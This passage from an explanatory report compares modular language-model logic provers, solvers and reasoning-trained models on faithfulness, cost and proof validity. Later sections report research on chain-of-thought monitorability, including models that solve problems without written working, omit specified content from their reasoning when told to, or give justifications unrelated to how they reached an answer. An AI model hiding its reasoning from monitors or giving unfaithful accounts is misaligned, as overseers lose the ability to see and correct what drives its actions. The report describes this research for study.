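Hiding the question from the final stage mainly supports completeness. It does not guarantee completeness on multiple-choice questions, because the prompt includes the answer choices and one of them may look right on its own. The design does not ensure necessity either, since the final stage could pick that choice whatever the last conclusion was.

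Some recent methods examine single steps or the model's internal states. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures how much a step draws on earlier text beyond the statements that support it. In Selection-Inference, the inference module cannot read that other text, so information from it can reach the module only through the selection. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to combine corrupted steps with an analysis of the model's internal states, and uses PrOntoQA as one of its tests. Checking that answers are right cannot replace these methods, because *RFEval* (2026) found no reliable connection between accuracy and faithfulness in reasoning-trained models.

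### How the selector can steer the answer

Because the selector receives the whole theory and the goal, it can compute an answer first and then choose premises that lead the inference module to it.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this problem in models that select words from a text and classify the text from those words alone. In a hypothetical example, a film review mentions Iran and says the reviewer was disappointed that the film was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it predicts "negative" from that word but passes only "disappointed" to the classifier. The classifier then labels the review negative using only "disappointed", although the selector had already made that decision because of "Iran".

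The selector can also pass on its decision in a way unrelated to the meaning of the words. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate model to predict the classifier's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, this model was right 69.1% of the time for a system whose two parts had trained together and 54.2% of the time for one whose parts had trained separately. This shows that the positions contained information about the decision, but not that the classifier used it.

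Creswell and Shanahan trained their modules separately and never trained the whole system to give right answers, so the modules had little opportunity to develop a private code. But the selector can still steer the inference module through the sentences it chooses. If it chooses R3 and F1, the inference module receives one sentence about being quiet and one about Anne, which is a strong hint that "Anne is quiet" is the wanted conclusion, even though the module never sees the goal.

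The inference module can also use facts learned in training. Given only "Iron is a metal", it could write "Iron conducts electricity", because this appears many times in its training data. Hiding the question does not prevent this. Theories with made-up categories, like those in PrOntoQA, reduce the problem in a test but not in ordinary use.

In both cases, the answer depends on a wrong step, so the proof is faithful in the data-flow sense but invalid. Even when every step is valid, the trace does not show why the selector chose R1 instead of R2.

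### Checking the steps anyway

The best reply is that a reader does not need to know why the selector chose its premises. "Anne is nice" follows from F1 and R1 whether the selector planned the proof, guessed the answer or picked the two statements at random. A checker that tests each conclusion against only its cited premises will reject "Anne is quiet" when the cited premises are R3 and F1, and "Iron conducts electricity" when the only cited premise is "Iron is a metal".

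Steering also cannot produce a valid proof of something false in a consistent theory. The selector can influence which proof the system finds, or whether it finds one, but not what follows from the theory. Ignored statements do not affect a proof's validity either, because in ordinary logic adding a premise never makes a valid proof invalid.

This reply does not cover every kind of question. In the film review, "interesting" and "disappointed" suggest different verdicts and have to be weighed against each other. A selector that passes along only one of them can determine the result even if every step is valid. Similarly, when legal rules override each other, a conclusion may follow from the selected rules but be wrong because the selector left out an exception.

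It also does not cover the answer "unknown". The selector may never have tried the right premises, and the trace does not record which ones it skipped.

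## Counting calls, time and compute

A prover that tries more premises misses fewer proofs, but every attempt takes at least one more call to a language model. Before building anything, a developer can estimate the number of calls by tracing the design by hand on a small problem.

### Calls for one proof

The "Anne is quiet" example has seven given statements. If Selection-Inference chooses premises by likelihood, it scores all seven to pick R1 and the other six to pick F1, then generates "Anne is nice". That makes 13 scorings and one generation. The second step selects three premises from a context of eight statements, which takes 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 scorings and one more generation. The two steps take 36 calls in total.

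This count assumes that the program never scores a statement it has already selected and can detect the end of a selection without scoring. If it has to score "Therefore" to detect the end, that adds seven to nine scorings. A selector that writes labels makes all its choices for a step in one call, so the whole proof takes four calls.

LAMBADA makes ten module calls for the same proof:

| Goal | Fact Check | Rule Selection | Goal Decomposition | Sign Agreement |
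|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is quiet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anne is nice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anne is kind | 1 | | | |
| Anne is young | 1 | | | |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

One module call can require several model calls. Fact Check makes two calls per try and has up to two tries. It makes four calls each for "Anne is quiet" and "Anne is nice", and two for each of the other goals if it picks the right fact first. Rule Selection makes three calls, one to extract the conclusions of all the rules and one comparison for each of two goals. With the other four calls, the total is 19 model calls.

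Failing to find a proof can take more model calls than finding one. For "Bob is quiet", LAMBADA makes only nine module calls, but all four fact checks fail, which brings the total to 22 model calls.

| Method | Model calls for "Anne is quiet" | Rounds of calls, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | 1 |
| Selection-Inference with labels | 4 | 4 |
| Iterative ProofWriter | 4 | 4 |
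| FaiRR | 7 | 7 |
| LAMBADA | 19 | 19 |
| Selection-Inference with likelihoods | 36 | 7 |

### Larger problems

Suppose a theory has n statements and m consequences, and a proof has T steps with p premises each. In a simple chain, T equals the depth, while a branching proof has more steps than its depth. The numbers of calls are then:

```
chain of thought          1
deriving everything       m + 1
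selection by label        2T
selection by likelihood   p·(nT + T(T−1)/2) − T·p(p−1)/2  scorings
                          + T generations
```

For a problem with 25 statements and a five-step proof that uses two premises per step, selecting premises by likelihood takes 265 scorings and five generations, while selecting them by label takes ten calls.

A beam search over T steps that keeps b traces and tries k next steps for each one examines k + bk(T − 1) candidates. Each candidate takes three calls, one each for selection, inference and scoring. With two traces, three candidates per trace and five steps, that is 27 candidates and 81 calls, compared with ten calls without search. Deciding when to stop adds at most one call per trace at each step.

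For a backward search, the number of goals matters most. If r rules match each goal and each rule has c conditions, a search to depth D can visit this many goals:

```
1 + rc + (rc)² + … + (rc)^D
```

A chain of depth 5 with one matching rule and one condition at each level has six goals, which take 38 model calls in LAMBADA. With two rules and two conditions at each level, there could be 1,365 goals, though a cache would save much of the work because many would be repeats.

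In 2022, Kazemi and colleagues found that Selection-Inference made 3.8 times as many calls as LAMBADA on ProofWriter at depth 1 and 11.8 times as many at depth 5. They probably counted every scored statement as a call. If Selection-Inference had used one call per premise and one per conclusion, five steps would have taken at most 20 calls. LAMBADA would then have averaged fewer than two, too few for one Fact Check and the comparison of rules that follows it. LAMBADA's advantage therefore depends on how the selector works. If the selector used labels, Selection-Inference would need ten calls for the depth-5 chain, fewer than LAMBADA's 38. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that LAMBADA needs many more calls than chain of thought.

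### Tokens, compute and waiting time

The number of calls is not enough to measure cost, because calls vary too much in size. Providers usually charge by the token, with different prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. In a scoring call, the model writes nothing but may have to reread the worked examples, the theory and the goal.

Compute also depends on model size. A common estimate is two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model can process 40 tokens with the compute a 280-billion-parameter model uses for one. In 2022, the smaller Gopher model with Selection-Inference beat the larger one with chain of thought. It also used less compute if it processed fewer than 40 times as many tokens. With hundreds of scorings per problem, staying below that limit would require some way to avoid processing the same prompt each time.

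Waiting time depends on which calls must wait for others. LAMBADA can't look for the fact "Anne is kind" until Goal Decomposition has produced that subgoal from R1. Kazemi and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, because language models process calls faster in batches than one at a time. In Selection-Inference, the seven scorings that lead to R1 are independent and can run together, followed by the six that lead to F1. Its 36 calls therefore take only seven rounds.

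A backward prover could also work on "Anne is nice" and "Anne is young" at the same time. This would shorten the wait when both have proofs, but if one failed, the work on the other would be wasted.

Caching avoids repeated calls. LAMBADA caches results for whole goals, but each module can also have its own cache. A search can then reuse the rules it found for a goal even when it has to search below that goal again.

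Scoring statements takes less compute if the model processes the shared part of their prompts once and stores the result. Suppose the examples, theory and goal take 1,000 tokens and each statement takes five. The 13 scorings in the first step then process about 13,000 tokens without sharing and about 1,065 with it. The part that changes must come at the end of the prompt.

Batching problems makes better use of the hardware and raises the number solved per hour, but it does not shorten the chain of dependent calls for any one problem.

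### Measured costs

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Lee and Hwang reported that SymBa used 880,106 tokens, cost $27.22 and took 1.15 hours on 300 ProofWriter problems with GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives averages per problem. In least-to-most prompting, the model splits a question into subquestions and then answers them in order.

| Method | Tokens | Price | Time | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
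| Chain of thought | 675 | $0.03 | 7 s | 70.5% |
| Least-to-most | 4,953 | $0.16 | 14 s | 71.5% |
| LAMBADA | 22,085 | $0.74 | 288 s | 69.7% |
| SymBa | 2,934 | $0.09 | 14 s | 79.8% |

SymBa was about 21 times as fast as LAMBADA and used about an eighth of the tokens, because its solver replaces many of the model calls. SymBa cost $19.20 more in total than chain of thought and gave about 28 more right answers, or roughly 69 cents per additional right answer. LAMBADA cost 28 times as much as chain of thought and was no more accurate, though it was not designed for closed-world problems like these.

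Lee and Hwang paid $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.05 per 1,000 output tokens. At these rates, the prices imply that chain of thought produced about 97,000 output tokens and SymBa about 41,000. SymBa produced less than half as much text but took almost twice as long, probably because each call had to finish before the next could start.

For NLProofS, Yang and colleagues measured time per EntailmentBank problem in 2022, running one problem at a time:

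| Version | Time | Trees fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof in one pass | 1.9 s | 27.1% |
| One step at a time, no search | 2.2 s | 31.8% |
| Search without the verifier's score | 3.3 s | 31.9% |
| Full system | 4.4 s | 33.3% |

Generating the proof one step at a time instead of in one pass added 0.3 seconds and 4.7 points. Adding the search doubled the time and added another 1.5 points. That is a small improvement in matching the annotators' trees for the extra time, but the search also removed many invalid steps and raised answer accuracy on RuleTaker from 64.3% to 99.3%.

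In systems with a symbolic solver, the language model still takes up most of the time. *SymbolLKG* (2026) describes a system that turns a text into a graph of logical statements and passes it to a solver. With Llama 3.3 70B, the system took an average of 122.2 seconds per logic problem, over 99% of it in model calls. A faster solver would therefore save almost no time. Reusing the graph saves much more, because a new question about the same text then takes a search of less than 0.1 seconds and one model call of about ten seconds.

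The extra cost of a solver can stay moderate as proofs get deeper. *PrologMCP* (2026) reports tokens per question for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without access to Prolog:

| Method | Depth 2 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 741 | 971 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 857 | 1,068 |
| Translation for Prolog | 1,257 | 1,595 |

All three grew by about a quarter to a third. At both depths, using Prolog took nearly 50% more tokens than reasoning. With o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, the reasoning became much longer on deeper problems, while the running time of the Prolog version grew more slowly.

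Some of the text these systems generate isn't needed for the proof. To evaluate HBLR, the backward system that translates only some sentences, Li and colleagues removed unnecessary steps from correct GPT-4 solutions. On ProofWriter, this left 81.6% of HBLR's reasoning, compared with 59.1% for SymbCoT, which translates the problem and reasons forward. These percentages don't show which system used fewer tokens in total.

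Checking steps requires additional calls. In Hybrid Reasoning, this overhead grows with the size of the proof tree, and Canoğlu and Qara suggest reducing it by sharing one translation among all the steps.

### What a verifier has to catch

If each step is right with probability q, independently of the others, a proof with T steps is entirely right with probability q^T:

| Steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
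|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |

A verifier can improve these odds if the program discards each rejected step and tries again. Let a be the share of right steps that the verifier accepts and w the share of wrong steps that it accepts:

```
chance that an accepted step is right = qa / (qa + (1 − q)w)
attempts per accepted step            = 1 / (qa + (1 − q)w)
```

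Suppose 95% of the steps are right and the verifier accepts every right step. To make 99% of the accepted steps right, it has to reject about 81% of the wrong ones. A five-step proof then succeeds 95% of the time instead of 77%. If writing a step and checking it take one call each, the proof takes about 10.4 calls on average, including retries of rejected steps, instead of five.

The developer could use those calls for repeated attempts instead. Suppose there are two possible answers and a proof with a wrong step always gives the wrong one. A majority vote among three independent proofs would then be right 87% of the time and take 15 calls. A verifier that catches 46% of the wrong steps would be equally accurate with about ten calls, so under these assumptions one that catches half of them is worth the calls it uses.

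A verifier helps less when the steps are already accurate. If 99% of the steps are right, a verifier that catches half of the errors raises the success rate of a five-step proof from 95.1% to 97.5%, and it still doubles the number of calls. It helps even less if the model writes the same wrong step on every attempt, or if the model's main fault is stopping too early, as it was in Hybrid Reasoning.

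### Giving the baseline the same budget

A modular prover makes many calls, which gives it an advantage over a single chain of thought regardless of its design. Comparisons usually correct for this with self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times and the most common answer is used.

Lee and Hwang compared SymBa with a single chain of thought. SymBa used 4.3 times as many tokens, enough for four chains, and LAMBADA used enough for 32. With independent errors and two possible answers, a vote among three chains would raise accuracy from 70.5% to 79.0%, almost the same as SymBa's 79.8%. Real errors are seldom independent, because a model often makes the same mistake each time, so the vote would probably score lower, though only a test could show by how much.

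With GPT-4, Cumulative Reasoning, an earlier system, beat a vote among 16 chains of thought on FOLIO by only 2.4 points.

Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, compared repeated sampling with a solver on a laptop. Their system has a small model translate puzzles about the order of objects into constraints. A program then compares the constraints with the source sentences and repairs simple mistakes, such as two names in the wrong order, before a solver finds the answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 120 puzzles with three, five or seven objects:

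| Method | Right answers | Calls | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 31.7% | 1 | 259 | 3.6 s |
| Chain of thought | 28.3% | 1 | 272 | 3.4 s |
| Vote among five chains | 28.3% | 5 | 619 | 16.5 s |
| Translation and solver | 27.5% | 1 | 703 | 11.6 s |
| Translation, repair and solver | 93.3% | 1 | 703 | 11.3 s |

Five samples were no more accurate than one. Nearly all of the system's advantage came from the repairs, which needed no further model calls. However, the baselines were limited to 128 tokens per answer, while the translation was allowed at least 1,024. The comparison was unfair to the baselines, because 128 tokens is very little room to work out the order of seven objects.

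The solver system used fewer calls and less time than the vote, but more tokens. The vote's token count is less than half the total for five single chains, so it probably includes the shared prompt only once. If the model had to process the prompt again for each sample, the vote would use about 1,360 tokens, nearly twice as many as the solver system. Running all five samples at once might reduce the vote's time to three or four seconds. Ramírez and Alvarez point out that their time savings apply only when the samples run one after another.

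They express the trade-off in two formulas, where k is the number of samples:

```
cost of voting        ≈ k × (cost of one answer) + vote
cost of a solver system = translation + checking + solving + repair
```

Solving and repair use few resources, so the solver system saves resources only if one translation uses fewer than the samples it replaces. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes how symbolic stages add a fixed overhead to each task, while sampling multiplies the resources used for the model's answer. If a single direct answer is already reliable, it uses fewer resources than either method. This was the case in another of Ramírez and Alvarez's tests, where Qwen did better by answering directly.

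Voting on answers doesn't produce a better proof. Several chains with different mistakes may reach the winning answer, and the program still has to choose which chain to show. A fair baseline for a prover would generate several complete proofs within the same budget, check each one, and return one that passes.

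## Modular provers compared with reasoning-trained models

In most of the comparisons so far, the baseline was a chain of thought from a model without special training in reasoning. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning-trained models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length before answering, usually by reinforcement learning. Such a model can try a rule, abandon it if it doesn't help the proof, and try another, all in a single output. If one call to the model produces the right answer and a valid proof, a pipeline of selectors, verifiers and search programs adds little.

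### Three generations of models on PrOntoQA

McGinness and Baumgartner gave the same 300 PrOntoQA problems to leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. The problems were split equally among those needing one, two and three steps. They were the hardest kind of PrOntoQA problem because their theories contradicted general knowledge and contained distractors. The answers were true or false, so guessing would score about 50%.

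They tried six prompts. One only asked the question, one added an instruction to think step by step, and one also gave a worked example. The other three taught the model forward chaining, backward chaining, or the magic set transformation, which combines them. These are the label accuracies:

| Model | Question only | Step by step | Worked example | Forward | Backward | Magic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
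| GPT-3, 2023 | 47% | 65% | 66% | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| Gemini, 2023 | 48% | 40.7% | 74% | 72% | 56% | 77% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 83% | 75% | 94% | 95% | 98.7% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 73.3% | 86.3% | 92% | 98.3% | 93.3% | 91% |
| Claude Opus, 2024 | 83% | 83.7% | 85% | 97.3% | 94.7% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 93.3% | 93% | 93% | 95.3% | 95% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 94.3% | 95.7% | 91.7% | 97% | 97% | not run |
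| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| o3, 2025 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 100% | 100% | not run | not run |

Limited resources cut some of the 2025 runs short, and o3's score for forward chaining covers only 123 problems.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to perfect with every prompt, and o3 was close to perfect with three of its four prompts. With the fourth, which told it to think step by step, o3 scored 90.7%. The 2024 models improved on GPT-4 only when the prompt gave little help. McGinness and Baumgartner attribute that improvement to chain of thought, which the newer models used without being asked. GPT-4 usually answered the bare question with a single word and was right 83% of the time.

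These problems were too shallow to show what training in reasoning can replace. With the backward prompt, GPT-4 had already reached 98.7% in 2023, or four wrong answers out of 300. The pipelines in earlier sections mostly failed on proofs of five or more steps, and the proofs in this test have at most three.

### Complete reasoning in the requested order

McGinness and Baumgartner also compared the reasoning behind each right answer with the reference proof. They used 118 text patterns to find the facts and rules in the responses, and read 835 responses themselves. They counted reasoning as complete if it contained every fact and rule in the reference proof. For the three 2025 models, at least 99% of right answers had complete reasoning with every prompt.

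The second check was whether these items came in the order that the prompt asked for. McGinness and Baumgartner call this faithfulness, but it measures whether the model followed instructions, not whether its answer depended on the proof. Almost all the models above GPT-3's level could write a forward proof in order. Backward proofs separated the generations:

| Model | Right answers with the steps in backward order |
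|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 68% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 72% |
| Claude Opus, 2024 | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 99.2% |

In 2022, PaLM's backward proofs were much worse than its forward ones, and LAMBADA needed a program to keep track of the subgoals. By 2025, a model could write backward proofs with only a prompt, at least for proofs of three steps.

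Neither check tests whether the steps are valid. The program that compares the order of the steps skips anything that is not the next item on its list, so a response with an invalid step between two correct ones would pass.

### Small models with a solver

McGinness and Baumgartner tested a much simpler pipeline on the same problems. Each of three small open models translated the problems into a standard form, which a program then converted for the solver Z3. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Falcon 3 (10 billion) all scored between 98.3% and 100%.

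| System | Tokens per problem | Arithmetic operations | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, forward prompt | 945 | 763 trillion | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, forward prompt | 2,531 | 195 trillion | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1, question only | 1,928 | 148 trillion | 94.3% |
| Phi-4 and Z3, three examples and repair | 1,899 | 53 trillion | 100% |
| Gemma 3 and Z3, three examples | 1,900 | 42 trillion | 100% |
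| Gemma 3 and Z3, one example and repair | 1,293 | 28 trillion | 99.3% |

McGinness and Baumgartner report that the small models with Z3 used about 20% as much compute as DeepSeek-R1. The exact share depends on which results one compares. Gemma 3 with three examples used 21% as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 did with the forward prompt, and 28% as much as DeepSeek-R1 did with the question alone. Z3 itself took under half a second, nearly all of it to start up and read the problem.

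The pipeline with Gemma 3 used less compute than DeepSeek-R1 mostly because Gemma 3 is a smaller model. The two models processed almost the same number of tokens when DeepSeek-R1 received only the question, but DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and Gemma 3 uses 12 billion. The main results don't include the small models without Z3, so they don't show how much the solver added. They also can't show whether the pipeline used less compute than o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of those models.

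The repair stage works because every PrOntoQA goal is either true or false. Z3 tests both the goal and its negation, and if it gets the same result for both, the system prompts the model to correct its translation. In an open-world theory, Z3 would also get the same result for both when the goal is unknown, as with "Bob is quiet", and the system would try to repair a correct translation.

### The case for a single call

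The best argument against pipelines is that they were built to compensate for faults that newer models no longer have, or have much less often. GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model, answered 96.0% of Canoğlu and Qara's ProofWriter problems correctly with a plain chain of thought. Hybrid Reasoning raised this to 98.7%, but it required translating and checking every step. A developer who only needs the answer might reasonably skip that extra work.

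Some of what pipelines did with separate calls also works inside one text. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, use a prompt that gives every rule a label and makes the model keep a written list of what it knows, called KB. For Anne, the output could look like this:

```
KB = {Anne is kind, Anne is young}
=> F(KB("Anne is kind"), R1) => "Anne is nice"
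KB = {Anne is kind, Anne is young, Anne is nice}
=> F(KB("Anne is nice", "Anne is young"), R3) => "Anne is quiet"
```

In each line, the model selects premises, draws a conclusion and adds it to the list, which is the Selection-Inference loop run in a single call. But the model can still read the whole theory and the goal, so it can copy a conclusion instead of deriving it from the premises it selected.

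A long text also puts a label far from the rule it stands for, and the model may lose track of what the rule says. Nguyen and colleagues address this by changing the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In selected parts of the network, they strengthen the link between a label and its rule's text and block the links to other rules. They report that Qwen3 32B with this change was competitive with older systems that call GPT-4 several times or combine it with a solver, though the comparison covers only answers.

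A pipeline can still help on harder problems, at least with cheap models. On the hardest level of ProverQA, Hybrid Reasoning still clearly outscored chain of thought. But most of the five models Canoğlu and Qara tested are the budget versions in their families, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models would do. On LogicGraph, Gemini 3 Pro found a valid proof for nearly every problem, and ProverQA's nine steps seem unlikely to be much of an obstacle for models that prove open conjectures in mathematics.

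### Whether right answers come with valid proofs

A model can have high label accuracy and still produce bad proofs, as PaLM did in 2022. Zheng and colleagues looked for this problem by giving 1,083 problems to ten models and examining the 10,830 answers. Five models were reasoning-trained: DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models trained on its output, QwQ-32B and o4-mini. The other five were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The problems came from PrOntoQA-OOD (four steps), ProofWriter (five steps) and FOLIO, excluding those whose answer was "unknown".

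Their audit works like this:

1. GPT-4o translates the theory, the goal and every sentence of the model's reasoning into logic.
2. The prover Vampire tests whether each sentence follows from the theory, contradicts it, or does neither.
3. A program goes through the sentences that follow and keeps each one that adds something new.
4. Vampire tests whether the sentences it kept imply the right answer.

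Right answers then fall into four groups:

| Sentences that follow from the theory | Do they imply the answer? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| all | yes | a complete proof |
| some | yes | GPT-4o adds "The dog eats the dog" to a proof that doesn't need it |
| all | no | GPT-3.5 proves "Anne is big" when the goal is "Fiona is not big" |
| some | no | a 7-billion-parameter model adds information that the theory lacks to complete a proof about Sally |

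On PrOntoQA-OOD, over 96% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were in the first group. General models such as Llama 3.1 8B gave right answers about as often, but many of their answers had no valid proof. Every goal in this set is true, so a model that always answered "true" would score 100%. The difference in the proofs is therefore more informative than the similar accuracy, and it favours training in reasoning.

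On ProofWriter, even the reasoning-trained models sometimes gave a right answer with an incomplete or invalid proof. They also gave wrong answers after writing down enough to reach the right one, as QwQ-32B did on a question about whether Fiona was green.

Because Vampire tests each sentence against the whole theory, the audit would also accept the bad trace from the first section. The 96% is therefore an upper limit on the share of DeepSeek-R1's proofs in which each step follows from the premises it uses.

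The audit can also mark a correct step as faulty if GPT-4o mistranslates it. Zheng and colleagues labelled the steps of 20 answers per model and test set by hand and compared their labels with the audit's using macro-F1, which weights each kind of label equally. On ProofWriter, the audit averaged 91.2% over the ten models but only 52.2% for DeepSeek-R1. When a model makes very few mistakes, misreading one or two steps can lower macro-F1 sharply, so the low score doesn't mean that half of the labels were wrong. Still, it makes the evidence about DeepSeek-R1's faults on ProofWriter rather weak.

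Asking a language model to judge the proofs would have been worse. As judges of individual ProofWriter steps, GPT-4o averaged 49.4% and DeepSeek-R1 42.4%. Both often rejected correct steps that left part of the inference unstated. Zheng and colleagues also had the three methods sort 200 reference proofs, three quarters of which they had altered, into the four groups:

| Method | Sorted correctly | Time per problem |
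|---|---|---|
| Translation and Vampire | 99% | about 9 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 90% | 96 s |
| GPT-4o as judge | 81% | about 6 s |

A reasoning-trained model that writes good proofs is therefore not necessarily a good replacement for the checker.

### Proofs in a formal language

The proof tasks of Arkoudas and Batzoglou need no translator, because the models write in a formal language. The problems are abstract, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The problems and proofs fit in a few pages, so a model can't fail merely because it ran out of space.

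Training in reasoning seemed to help a great deal with basic proof writing, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was far ahead of GPT-4.1, which has no such training. On a harder task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. o4-mini was in the bottom half of the 24 models on most of the proof tasks, although it had solved 99.5% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition for school students that graded only final answers. On some of the hardest tasks, every model failed. The models date from late 2024 onward. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report very rapid progress over that period, so scores from 2025 probably understate what the strongest models can do now.

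They also found that models wrote proof steps that they rejected when asked about them separately. In the example, a model might write "Anne is kind, so by R3 Anne is quiet" in the middle of a proof, but answer no when asked separately whether F1 and R3 imply that Anne is quiet. Even the best models did this often.

If a model can recognise its own bad steps when it sees them in isolation, that is a good reason to keep one part of a modular prover, the restriction on what the model sees. A second call that shows the model only the conclusion and the cited premises can catch some of those steps, without a different model or a symbolic prover. Selection-Inference introduced this restriction for writing conclusions, and it seems at least as useful for checking them.

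### What visible reasoning shows about the answer

If a reasoning-trained model's visible text is the reasoning that led to its answer, it already provides the faithfulness that Selection-Inference has by construction. The case for relying on that text is reasonably good. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reading a model's chain of thought can reveal an intention to misbehave. They recommend using this alongside other safety methods, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile.

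Training in reasoning also seems to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without such training. That test used only one kind of influence, hints about what the user believed, on one set of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but argues for it differently each time. Reasoning-trained models were more faithful here too, though not entirely.

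More recent evidence points the other way. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its pre-release tests of new models. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor a model's behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

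One of those properties is that a model needs to write its reasoning down. AISI's researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. *AI Has Learned "Mental Arithmetic"* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems estimated to take up to about 6 minutes.

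Most of the theories in this report are easier than that. A person needs perhaps a minute or two to solve a ProofWriter problem of depth 5. If a model can find the answer without writing anything, the proof it then writes may be a justification for an answer it already has. Lanham and colleagues' results suggested that models rely on their written reasoning most when they can't solve the problem without it. If so, stronger models will depend less on their visible proofs, at least on problems of a fixed difficulty.

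AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to do this, the tests don't show how often it happens in normal use. The tests also didn't cover logic problems, where a model has no obvious reason to hide a premise.

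Faithfulness matters less for a proof from stated premises than for monitoring an agent for bad intentions. Someone monitoring an agent needs to know what influenced it, whereas valid proof steps stay valid even if the model guessed the answer first. The reader or a program still has to check the steps.

### Free search with an independent checker

This suggests a different arrangement, in which a strong model can read any premises and work in any direction, and a separate program accepts or rejects the result. NLProofS and Cumulative Reasoning already separated proposing from checking, but their checkers were language models. In mathematics, the checker is now often Lean, which tests every step of a formal proof by fixed rules.

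The 1991 local smoothing conjecture is about how sharply waves can focus and for how long. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved it for every dimension. According to Yang Liang's Chinese-language report *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (2026), OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day, and then published both. The proof uses a new auxiliary equation, and it also settles two other well-known conjectures that follow from this one.

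Very little about this process is transparent by the standards of Selection-Inference. The published proof doesn't record which ideas the model tried and dropped, and the Lean version came only after the model had found the proof, though neither fact affects whether the theorem is true.

Lean's contribution is easiest to see in results that have no Lean version. OpenAI had released many other results earlier that month, and said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it also shared Lean versions, but not every result had one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an outside index of part of that release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a formal version "could have issues". The same model wrote all the papers, but readers can rely on the checked ones now and have to wait for experts to go through the rest.

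Lean verifies only the exact statement it receives. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many such spaces, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim.

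A person therefore still has to check that the formal statement means what it should, which takes much less work than reading the proof. In the example with Anne, this means comparing eight formulas with their sentences, one for each statement in the theory and one for the goal. If the formula for R3 requires people to be both nice and young to be quiet, the reader can accept a passing proof of any length. A system that translates the model's English steps must also translate those steps correctly, or it will reject good proofs.

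Translating the theory is also the weak point of this arrangement outside mathematics. Zheng and colleagues' audit could not process 31.9% of the FOLIO answers, compared with about 1% on each of the other two sets. The system had three attempts at each translation and could compare the result with the known right answer, which nobody has for a new question. The errors were of ordinary kinds:

- The translator read "either a plant or an animal" as allowing both.
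- It used two different predicates for "referee observer" in the same problem.
- It left out that BtoB 4u is a boy band, which the proof needed.
- It wrote a comparison of two companies' revenues with a "greater than" sign, which the prover's notation doesn't allow.

Some problems also relied on knowledge missing from the theory, such as that "low" means "not high". A few had wrong labels, so the audit's disagreement with those labels was correct. *Lie to Me* points out that symbolic translation can't solve the faithfulness problem for questions that nobody can reasonably put into logic.

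A proof checker also can't confirm the answer "unknown", because there is no proof to check. For a small theory, a solver can confirm it by deriving every consequence of the formulas, as the iterative ProofWriter tried to do with a language model. This step is still necessary with a stronger model.
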